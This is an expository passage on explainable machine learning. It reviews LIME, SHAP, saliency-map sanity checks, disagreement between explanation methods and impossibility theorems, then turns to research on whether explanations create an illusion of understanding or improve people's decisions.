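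Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any review, so they knew which features an explanation should name. LIME found more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to models simple enough to understand without it, but weaker evidence for deep networks, where nobody knows which features an explanation should name. They concede that complete faithfulness is often impossible. If a model is highly nonlinear even near the input being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation, so they suggest measuring how well the linear explanation fits the model there and showing users the result.

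The explanation can also depend on which altered copies of the input LIME randomly draws. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME explanations have sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapts a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings fairly among its members. The features are the team, and the earnings are the difference between the prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. How much a feature adds can depend on which other features the model already has, so the method averages over every order in which the features could arrive:

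φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The 46 features of the pneumonia records form about 7 × 10¹³ sets, so programs estimate the values from a sample. Many programs also assume that the features are independent, so, like partial dependence, they run the model on unrealistic patients.

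Lundberg and Lee proved that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties:

- The numbers add up exactly to the prediction.
- A feature that is absent gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number does not fall.

These are reasonable requirements, but an explanation that meets all of them can still fail to answer a simple question. Take two models with two yes-or-no features, and use (0,0) as the baseline:

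| Features | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 5 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 5 |
| (1,1) | 10 | 10 |

To explain model A's output of 10 at (1,1), SHAP averages what each feature adds across both possible orders. Whichever feature comes first adds nothing and the other adds 10, so each gets an average of 5. In model B each feature adds 5 in either order, so the explanation is the same. But removing one feature lowers the output from 10 to 0 in model A and from 10 to 5 in model B. If the features are having a job and having no missed payments, an applicant who is about to lose her job cannot tell from the explanation whether she will lose half her points or all of them.

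LIME also gives each feature 5 in both models if it weights the four combinations equally. But its linear model is wrong by 2.5 points at every combination in model A and fits model B perfectly, so a developer who checks the fit would notice the problem. SHAP's numbers add up to 10 in both models and provide no such warning. Researchers have since extended SHAP to report interactions between pairs of features. This version would attribute all of model A's 10 points to the combination and none of model B's. Molnar and colleagues say that most methods for measuring interactions still cannot identify those among three or more features.

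### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin argues that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

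This objection works against explanations that try to stand in for the whole model, but a narrower statement can be entirely true. A lender who tells an applicant "with one fewer missed payment you would have been approved" can confirm it by running the program again with that change. The statement leaves out almost everything about the program, but that does not make it false. If an explanation model disagrees with the original in one case in ten, an engineer can also find those cases, at least among the ones she has, by comparing the two models' outputs.

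Rudin goes further and argues that an explanation can match every prediction and still be false, because a second model can reach the same outputs from different features. Her example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to the program's scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race, although its other inputs are correlated with race. If its scores fall steeply between the ages of 18 and 25 and then level off, for example, a straight line cannot follow that curve. If one racial group is also younger on average, the linear model can use race to reduce some of the resulting error.

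She suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A judge would then be less likely to mistake them for an account of what the program computes, though the new name would not make them more accurate.

### Babic's argument against requiring explanations in medicine

Boris Babic and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2021 that health care should not require black boxes to be explainable. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they reasoned that the black box still makes the decision, and that an explanation fitted to it afterwards reveals little about how. Such an explanation leaves doctors with what they call "ersatz understanding".

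Another objection is that changing a few pixels of an image can produce an explanation that contradicts the original one, which would make a doctor doubt the device. The explanation method is at fault only if the network's behaviour stays the same, because a faithful explanation should change when that behaviour changes.

Their last reason concerns accountability. A medical system may contain several black boxes, so an investigator would have to combine partial explanations to find out what went wrong. This is difficult in practice, but an investigator with no explanations would have a harder task.

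Babic and colleagues make an exception when patients compete for something scarce, such as dialysis machines. In those cases they would use an interpretable model from the start and accept some loss of accuracy to make the procedure fair. They agree with Rudin about rationing, but in much of the rest of medicine they agree with people who put performance first. Molnar could agree that the law should not require post hoc explanations, since his argument requires only that they be useful to developers who choose them.

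### Testing whether an explanation depends on the model

Even without knowing the right explanation, researchers can test for one kind of failure by changing the model drastically and checking whether the explanation changes too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a prediction. Its co-authors include Ian Goodfellow, whom Molnar's thread links to some of the objections.

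In their first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, to destroy everything it had learned. After each step they compared the new map with the original, using several measures of similarity. In the second test they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might carry the label "shirt". They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

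Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods by randomising a network's weights and checking whether the maps the methods produced changed. Two methods passed. One computes the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each pixel changes slightly. The other, GradCAM, does something similar in a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed, as did a combination of it with GradCAM. The maps from these two methods stayed the same and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and involves no trained model. A doctor who used either method to check a network would have seen the same convincing outlines whether or not the network had learned anything.

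Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomized, but the pattern of which pixels counted for and against the prediction changed almost immediately. Someone who only looked at the picture could easily have missed that change.

Later work qualified the results of this test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, even a random network may produce a map of that object, because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers therefore built pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks, and they concluded that such tests gave no reason to prefer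 the plain gradient. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reported that randomising the weights changed the maps from every method it examined that leaves the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the test, applying it to a new kind of image model, and finds that the maps change a great deal when the weights do. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map could change with every change in the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. A map can also be too vague to help. Rudin gives an example in which the map of evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of evidence that it shows a flute.

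### Explanations that hide a biased model

A model's owner may want the explanation to be wrong. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites Slack and colleagues (2020), who showed that people can manipulate LIME and SHAP to make a biased model look fair.

LIME and SHAP can be fooled because they test the model on altered copies of cases, many of which look unlike any real application. A lender could write a program that recognises these copies and applies a harmless rule to them, but rejects real applicants because of their race. LIME or SHAP would then mostly describe the harmless rule. A regulator could still catch the lender by comparing real applicants' approval rates by race, and should not accept a post hoc explanation as proof of fairness from a company with something to hide.

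### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Twenty-two said they almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found the methods disagreed. One had seen an applicant's bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

To measure how common this is, Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of features that two explanations have in common among the k most important:

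feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists. On news articles, rank agreement among the top eleven words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On the COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between two gradient methods that work on single pixels was 0.001.

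Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. Suppose a lender's score is 20, plus 3 for each thousand of monthly income, minus 12 for each missed payment. An applicant earns ten thousand a month and has missed one payment. The gradient method gives income 3 and missed payments −12, so missed payments appear more important. A method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value gives income 30 and missed payments −12, so income appears more important. Both describe this simple model correctly, because the gradient shows how much one more missed payment would change the score, while the product shows how much each feature contributes to the current score.

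Krishna and colleagues' results fit the interpretation that explanation methods disagree because they serve different purposes. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of the input, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different groups disagreed. Differences in purpose probably do not explain all the disagreement, though, since it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

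When explanations conflict, people who use the methods seldom know which one to rely on. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to researchers and engineers and asked how they would choose. In 86% of the answers, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree more. Users then see fewer conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so they still need to be tested against the model.

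### The impossibility theorems

The example with models A and B is a special case of a general result. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at some of the tasks for which people use them. The theorem covers every method that has two properties. The method is complete if the features' numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline average:

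Σ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A feature attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the number the method gives a feature depends only on that feature's function.

If a model has only one feature, completeness requires the number assigned to that feature to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose the feature is income, and a borrower who earns four thousand a month scores 60 when the average score is 50. Income then gets 10. In one model her score would rise to 65 if she earned five thousand, and in another it would fall to 55. Both models can have an average of 50 because their scores for other incomes can differ. She therefore cannot tell from the 10 whether earning more would raise her score.

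Bilodeau and colleagues treat the explanation as evidence in a test between two hypotheses, such as "raising income raises the score" and "raising income lowers it". Let the sensitivity and specificity of the test be its chances of giving the right answer under each hypothesis, for the model on which it does worst. They prove that:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the explanation and flips a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is already the maximum.

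The theorem depends on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the case, and the baseline must include some values outside the small range the user is asking about. Second, the class of models must be flexible enough to behave in any given way near the case and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are this flexible, but linear models are not, and these methods work for linear models. The theorem does not cover LIME or the plain gradient because neither is both complete and linear. The gradient reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change in a feature matters, though it can fail for larger changes.

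A worst-case result doesn't settle whether the same problem arises in models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the explanations to predict what would happen when they changed a feature by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and the gradient methods sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was about as good as guessing on the three image datasets. The networks were small and the tasks were simple, but these were trained models rather than constructed counterexamples.

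Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that some rules for admitting patients had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Values near zero don't support that conclusion, because a feature can have large positive effects in some combinations and large negative effects in others, which cancel out.

They recommend running the model on altered cases and looking at what happens. To find out whether a model responds to a feature at all, a developer can try n random values of it. If the model's output cannot change faster than L per unit, and she wants to detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ, her chance of detecting it is at least:

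1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L at 1, ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.05, five runs give a chance of 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features have to change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. A fast program can do that many, but nobody could test every group of pixels in a large photograph this way.

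### Molnar's own list of pitfalls

Two years after his thread, Molnar and his co-authors listed the ways in which the tools he had recommended can mislead. They warned about hidden interactions and unrealistic cases, and against expecting one method to serve every purpose. They trained a model on twenty features of pure noise, and SHAP showed that the model relied on many of them. Permutation importance, which measures how much worse predictions on test data become when a feature's values are shuffled, showed that none of them mattered. Both results were correct, because the model used the features but they did not help it predict.

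An explanation also describes only one model, and another model trained on similar data might look different. Molnar and colleagues ran a simulation in which the outcome did not depend on a feature, but the partial dependence plot for a model trained on just 100 cases appeared to show an effect. They recommend training the model several times on new samples and plotting all the curves. If the curves point in different directions, the apparent effect is probably noise.

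Some variants of these methods avoid unrealistic cases by changing features together, as they change in the data. These variants can attribute an effect to a feature that the model never uses, because the feature is correlated with one that it does use. Molnar and colleagues say that such methods are informative about the data but not true to the model. A regulator who wants to know whether a program uses race needs a method that is true to the model, and would have to accept some unrealistic cases to get it.

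Molnar and his co-authors' advice on choosing a model is the biggest change from the thread, which put the best-performing model first. They now call it a mistake to use a complex model where an interpretable one would do about as well. They recommend starting with simple models and moving to a complex one only if the gain in accuracy is statistically significant and large enough to matter. This is close to Rudin's view, except that they keep post hoc tools for when a complex model meets that standard.

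### Why an approximation can still be useful

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal, accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate what a black box does. It argues that they can still improve users' functional understanding of the system, make teams of doctors and AI more accurate, and help doctors justify decisions in which AI played a part.

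The case for functional understanding, a working knowledge of how the system behaves, is good when someone can check the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified about 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. On newly collected web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. The researchers then trained a second version on data with many of the misleading words removed. It scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the web pages, so a developer who looked only at the test scores would have chosen the program that did worse on new pages.

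In another experiment, LIME's developers deliberately trained a program to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the program and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The developers had planted an obvious fault, so the experiment does not show how often LIME would expose a subtle one.

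An explanation method can be wrong fairly often and still help an engineer. Suppose a skin cancer network relies on a ruler in 10 of 100 photographs. The method flags the ruler in 8 of these and wrongly flags it in 9 of the others. The engineer can cover the ruler in all 17 photographs, run the network again, and confirm the fault. But a patient who receives one of the 9 false explanations has no way to find out that it is false.

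A mismatch between the explanation and the model also affects the claim about justification. If a doctor cites a patient's blood pressure because an explanation listed it, but the network relied on something else, the doctor has given a medical reason that did not produce the prediction. It may still be a good reason for the treatment, but then the doctor could have given it without the explanation. Trials can test the claim that teams become more accurate, and the result depends partly on how doctors interpret the explanations they see.

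### The missing foundations

Eight years after the thread, the field still had no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one, according to Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, in *Position* (2026). They used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and only 11% included a study with users. These percentages are approximate, because a hand check of 25 of the language model's answers found that 88% were correct.

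Research has shifted away from methods like LIME and SHAP, but practice has changed less. Papers on saliency maps and similar methods made up 18% of the total, fewer than papers on the concepts or circuits inside neural networks. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 70.6% of them used methods that assign importance to features, so the older tests still apply to tools in current use. Only 29.4% had chosen a method because rigorous research supported it, while 52.9% had chosen one because it was easy to use or well documented. Nearly a quarter had either assumed the explanations were faithful or not checked.

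Even so, 76.5% said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found people enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

One objection to their call for foundations is that deep learning succeeded before anyone could explain why, so explanation methods may too. This resembles LeCun's remark that working devices usually come before the theory of them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that anyone could see deep learning's predictions improving, while explanation methods have no comparable measure of progress. The inventor of a new method often cannot show that it is better than LIME, only that it produces different explanations.

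### What Molnar's answer can still support

Molnar's reply about performance holds up for faults like the asthma rule, which his tools could probably have found in the pneumonia network. The researchers could have run the network twice, first with every patient marked as having asthma and then with every patient marked as not having it. If the network had learned the pattern as strongly as the readable models did, the average predicted risk would have been lower with asthma, and a doctor would have noticed. This test doesn't require a theory of how the network works, and its result is a fact about the network's predictions.

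Repairing the network would have been harder than redrawing a GAM's asthma curve, because the researchers would have had to check that retraining the network or correcting its output had not caused a new problem. The plot also would not have shown faults that appear only when several features combine, so a clean set of plots does not show that a network is safe.

The most reliable way to find out what would have changed a decision is still to rerun the program on an altered application. SHAP is a poor substitute because it divides the applicant's score among the features and may not show what a different application would score. It is better suited to a developer who wants a list of features to investigate.

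The reply about adoption is weaker. Explanations may well encourage people to use a system, but the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed were already using explanations that contradicted one another. A hospital that buys a network because its explanations look sensible still needs someone who can run the network on altered cases to check whether those explanations are true.

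## The objection that explanations give an illusion of understanding

A doctor can read an accurate explanation of a network and still wrongly feel that she understands the network. Molnar attributes this worry to Ian Goodfellow in a thread. More faithful explanation methods would not solve this problem, because the reader is misjudging her own understanding.

An explanation can change how well a person feels she understands a model, how well she can predict what it will do, and how good her decisions are when she uses it. One of these can improve without the others. For example, a loan officer might predict a model's scores perfectly and still approve applicants it wrongly scores as safe. Many experiments measure only one or two of the three, and their results may not hold for the rest.

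### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists described a similar illusion before anyone applied the idea to machine learning. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people think they understand ordinary things. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
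2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that requires knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Participants claimed to understand the items better before explaining them in writing than afterwards, an effect known as the illusion of explanatory depth. Keil (2003) reports that participants were greatly surprised at their own ignorance. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

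One possible cause of this illusion is that "How does this work?" has two meanings. Someone who asks it about a phone and a wireless speaker usually wants to know which buttons to press, not how radio waves carry sound. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism. A loan officer who uses a scoring program every day could make the same mistake.

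The drop in ratings only roughly measures what people don't understand. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of particular gaps.

Rozenblit and Keil's participants were overconfident before they had read any explanation, and trying to write one made them less confident. The experiments show that people overrate their understanding of mechanisms, but not that explanations cause this. To support Goodfellow's objection, researchers need to study people who have received an explanation of a model.

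### Feeling that one understands a model

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people without technical training. They gave 40 participants in supervised sessions and 107 online workers a spreadsheet-like display that used SHAP to show how much each feature contributed to individual predictions. Participants used these explanations to form an idea of how the model behaved in general. They felt they understood the model less when the researchers examined their understanding.

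Generalising from explanations of single predictions is risky. Income may contribute most to the scores of three applicants but very little to the score of a fourth, who has missed many payments. The drop in self-rated understanding suggests that Chromik's participants had been overconfident, but it does not show that SHAP caused their overconfidence. In Bonezzi's experiments, people who had received no explanation of a parole algorithm also overrated their understanding of it.

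Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, come closer to testing the cause of the illusion. They found that believing an explanation is available can make people feel they understand an algorithm, even if they never read it. This feeling can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. Ostinelli and colleagues think access to an explanation makes people feel empowered. The effect depended partly on whether people thought the explanation would help them use the algorithm more effectively. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* proposes, as a related cause, that people may believe they already "know" whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system.

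These results support the claim that explanations create a false feeling of understanding, but the offer of an explanation must have caused the feeling here, because people had it without opening the explanation. If the effect extends to legal rights, Europe's right to an explanation could make borrowers feel they understand credit scores they have never asked about.

Technical training does not reliably protect people either. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Caruana and their co-authors studied how data scientists use SHAP and InterpretML, a package that fits GAMs. They interviewed six people to identify common problems in machine learning work, watched eleven data scientists try to uncover such problems with the tools, and surveyed 197. According to Jude's class summary of the paper (2020), the data scientists tended to over-trust the tools. Because GAMs are interpretable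 models, giving up post hoc explanations would not by itself avoid the problem. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists in general sometimes overestimate the depth and coherence of their understanding.

### Reading too much into a correct explanation

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested what people conclude from explanations that are certainly true. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and told them about a program that predicts the risk of chronic diseases. The program was a logistic regression for 101 participants and a decision tree for the other 99. Both models were simple enough for the researchers to check every explanation. Each participant saw four kinds:

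- the model itself, as an equation with a table of weights or as a drawing of the tree
- a chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
- a map of how one patient's prediction changes when two features vary
- a counterfactual, which states the smallest change that would have led to a better result for the patient.

After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about something the explanation showed, and the other was about something relevant that it did not show. For example, the importance chart might show that body mass index strongly affects the model's predictions, but not whether a higher index raises or lowers the predicted risk. The right answer to a statement that a higher index raises the predicted risk would then be "cannot infer".

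| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | Recognised what it did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are derived from Xuan and colleagues' regression results. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so participants did worse than chance at recognising the limits of three of the four explanations. The survey format may exaggerate the problem, because people may expect each statement to be either true or false and avoid the third option.

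Participants who wrongly drew a conclusion from the importance chart or the model itself were also more confident than those who realised they could not draw one. This is direct evidence for the objection, because the more confident participants had misunderstood a correct explanation.

Participants misread explanations of decision trees more often than those of logistic regression, by roughly six percentage points. The evidence for this difference is weak, because it only just reached statistical significance and was no longer significant when the researchers allowed it to vary with the type of explanation.

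Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are more likely to mislead. Their results only partly support this. Participants found the counterfactual hard to understand and misread it least. But they found the model itself just as hard, and did not misread it significantly less often than the map or the chart. Participants who understood more of what the explanations showed were also not significantly worse at recognising the explanations' limits.

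The results are still a reason not to choose an explanation by asking people which one they find clearest. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, participants rated explanations that show each feature's contribution as slightly easier to understand than counterfactuals or rules. Those ratings measure how well people feel they understand an explanation. Xuan's importance chart is similar to the explanations rated easiest, but its readers drew unsupported conclusions more often than readers of the counterfactual.

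### Predicting a clear model and correcting its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues measured how well people could predict a model's output and how good their decisions were. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model had two features or eight, and whether participants could see its weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

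The first experiment had 1,250 participants, of whom 252 worked without a model. The others practised on ten apartments and learned the true price after each estimate. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly better at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they did not follow the model more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. Both groups would have done better by following it more closely, because on average the model was more accurate than they were.

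The researchers also included apartments that the model priced badly. The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and does not use the number of bedrooms. For a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms alone add $700,000. People who could see the weights corrected this overestimate less than people who could not. The same thing happened in the second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices scaled down to typical American levels.

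Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the odd layout because the weights gave them so much information. Guessing the model's prediction first may have made this worse. People who saw the weights could guess correctly that the model would predict a high price, and may then have kept their own estimate close to it. People with the black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price, and this mistake may have helped them reach a better estimate.

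This is a problem for anyone who expects a readable model to help users catch its mistakes. But the people who saw the weights did understand the model better, so their understanding was not an illusion. They failed to apply it to an unusual case.

Reading the weights helped the researchers themselves. They saw that the model valued extra bathrooms too highly, and they used this to design the apartments that would expose the fault. They say this would have been harder with a black box. A hospital might likewise want its developers to study every weight before doctors use the model, but show doctors fewer of those details when they make decisions about a patient.

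### Whether explanations improve decisions

In 2021 Bansal and co-authors tested whether explanations help people and AI do better together. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and other products were favourable, and answered questions from a law school admission test. Help from the AI improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

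Whether explanations improve people's decisions depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people classified the sentiment of texts, and explanations made little difference. The paper attributes this small effect to the explanations adding little to what people already knew. This makes sense, since most people can tell whether a review is favourable but few can recognise a fake one.

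An explanation also helps more when people can use it to check the answer, according to the literature summarised in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*. If a program marks a suspected fracture on an X-ray, the doctor can look at that part of the bone, but she can't make a similar check if the program reports only that age contributed 0.3 to the score.

Language models can now write fluent, persuasive explanations for any prediction. In an experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also read neutral explanations, and lower among those who read explanations written to persuade. The comparison was exploratory, but it provides no evidence that more convincing explanations lead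 to better decisions.

The largest recent body of evidence is somewhat more favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers about people working with generative AI and combine their results. On average, people with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, and this gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

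Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison does not show cause and effect. Experiments with explanations may also differ from those without them in their tasks, participants or AI systems. The team also tested many such characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. They have checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

Even if explanations did cause the improvement, people might not have understood anything better. Suppose an AI system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without explanations, a user accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Explanations raise both figures by ten percentage points. Her results are then:

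- without explanations, 90 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.5 = 77 correct
- with explanations, 90 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.4 = 85 correct

She gets eight more questions right, but she catches four of the AI's ten mistakes instead of five. If an explanation makes people accept right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, it improves their accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time. To find out whether people have understood anything, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong, as Bansal's and Poursabzi-Sangdeh's teams did.

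### Molnar's reply, and whether care works

Molnar replies that the problem is old, since a linear model can also give readers the impression that the world is linear. He thinks people should use explanations carefully rather than give up on them.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came across an example of what he describes. In a pilot for their third experiment, people who had seen the clear two-feature model began giving estimates close to the model's before seeing its prediction. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the model's prices per bathroom and per square foot. This could be useful for ordinary apartments, but people who learn the housing market this way may also believe that a third bathroom is worth as much as the first.

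Scientific explanations have the same weakness. Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that they are always incomplete, because the world is too complex for anyone to list every cause and condition. He recommends that scientists treat explanations as provisional and expose what they have not understood with tools such as preregistration, which means recording their plans before they see the data. Similarly, an engineer who reads an explanation and concludes that a network ignores asthma can write this down before she tests it by switching asthma on and off.

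Most people who read explanations are not engineers with access to the network, so Molnar's advice helps them only if someone builds the care he recommends into the system. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this.

One is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the model's. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh's third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before the researchers introduced the model. The team then calculated the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards a prediction:

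weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice was similar for the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. People who saw the model's weights were also no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. They may have been more likely to notice the odd layouts because they had made their own estimates first. But the researchers had not designed the experiment to test this. They had also stopped asking people to guess the model's prediction, so either change could explain the result.

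In 2021, Buçinca and co-authors compared ordinary explanations with designs that make people think, for instance by asking for a decision before showing the AI's advice. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses a design by customer satisfaction would probably reject the most effective ones.

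Another method is to warn people about unusual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's fourth experiment, with 800 people, used two made-up apartments with too many bathrooms. Half the participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the model's weights once again corrected it less than people who did not. With the message, the two groups no longer differed significantly, and participants overall corrected the model more.

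The researchers knew which apartments were unusual because they had invented them. They suggest that developers could train a second model to recognise unusual cases, but this would not catch every fault. In the pneumonia records, for example, a patient with asthma may not look unusual, so a program that flags rare combinations could easily miss her. Asking the doctor to decide before seeing the prediction might work better. If the doctor has already written down that the patient needs intensive care, she is more likely to question a prediction of low risk.

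Explanations could also come with a note about their limits, which Xuan and colleagues recommend but did not test. The note on the importance chart could explain that the chart does not show whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk, since many participants wrongly concluded that it did. Asking people to explain the model in their own words lowers their confidence, as in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, but those experiments did not measure whether people made better decisions afterwards.

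Users might also learn from feedback on their decisions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identifies ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task. A loan officer may wait years for such feedback, and she will never find out whether the applicants she rejected would have repaid.

### The alternative of giving no explanation

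Someone who accepts Goodfellow's objection might conclude that a hospital should show doctors only the prediction and the model's record of accuracy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's black-box groups worked under roughly these conditions, seeing predictions without weights and learning during practice how accurate the model usually was. On ordinary apartments they did about as well as people with the clear two-feature model, and in the first two experiments they were better at correcting its largest mistake. The people who saw only predictions in the 2026 experiment with language models also seem to have done no worse without explanations. But in the study of deceptive hotel reviews, withholding explanations would have made people's decisions worse.

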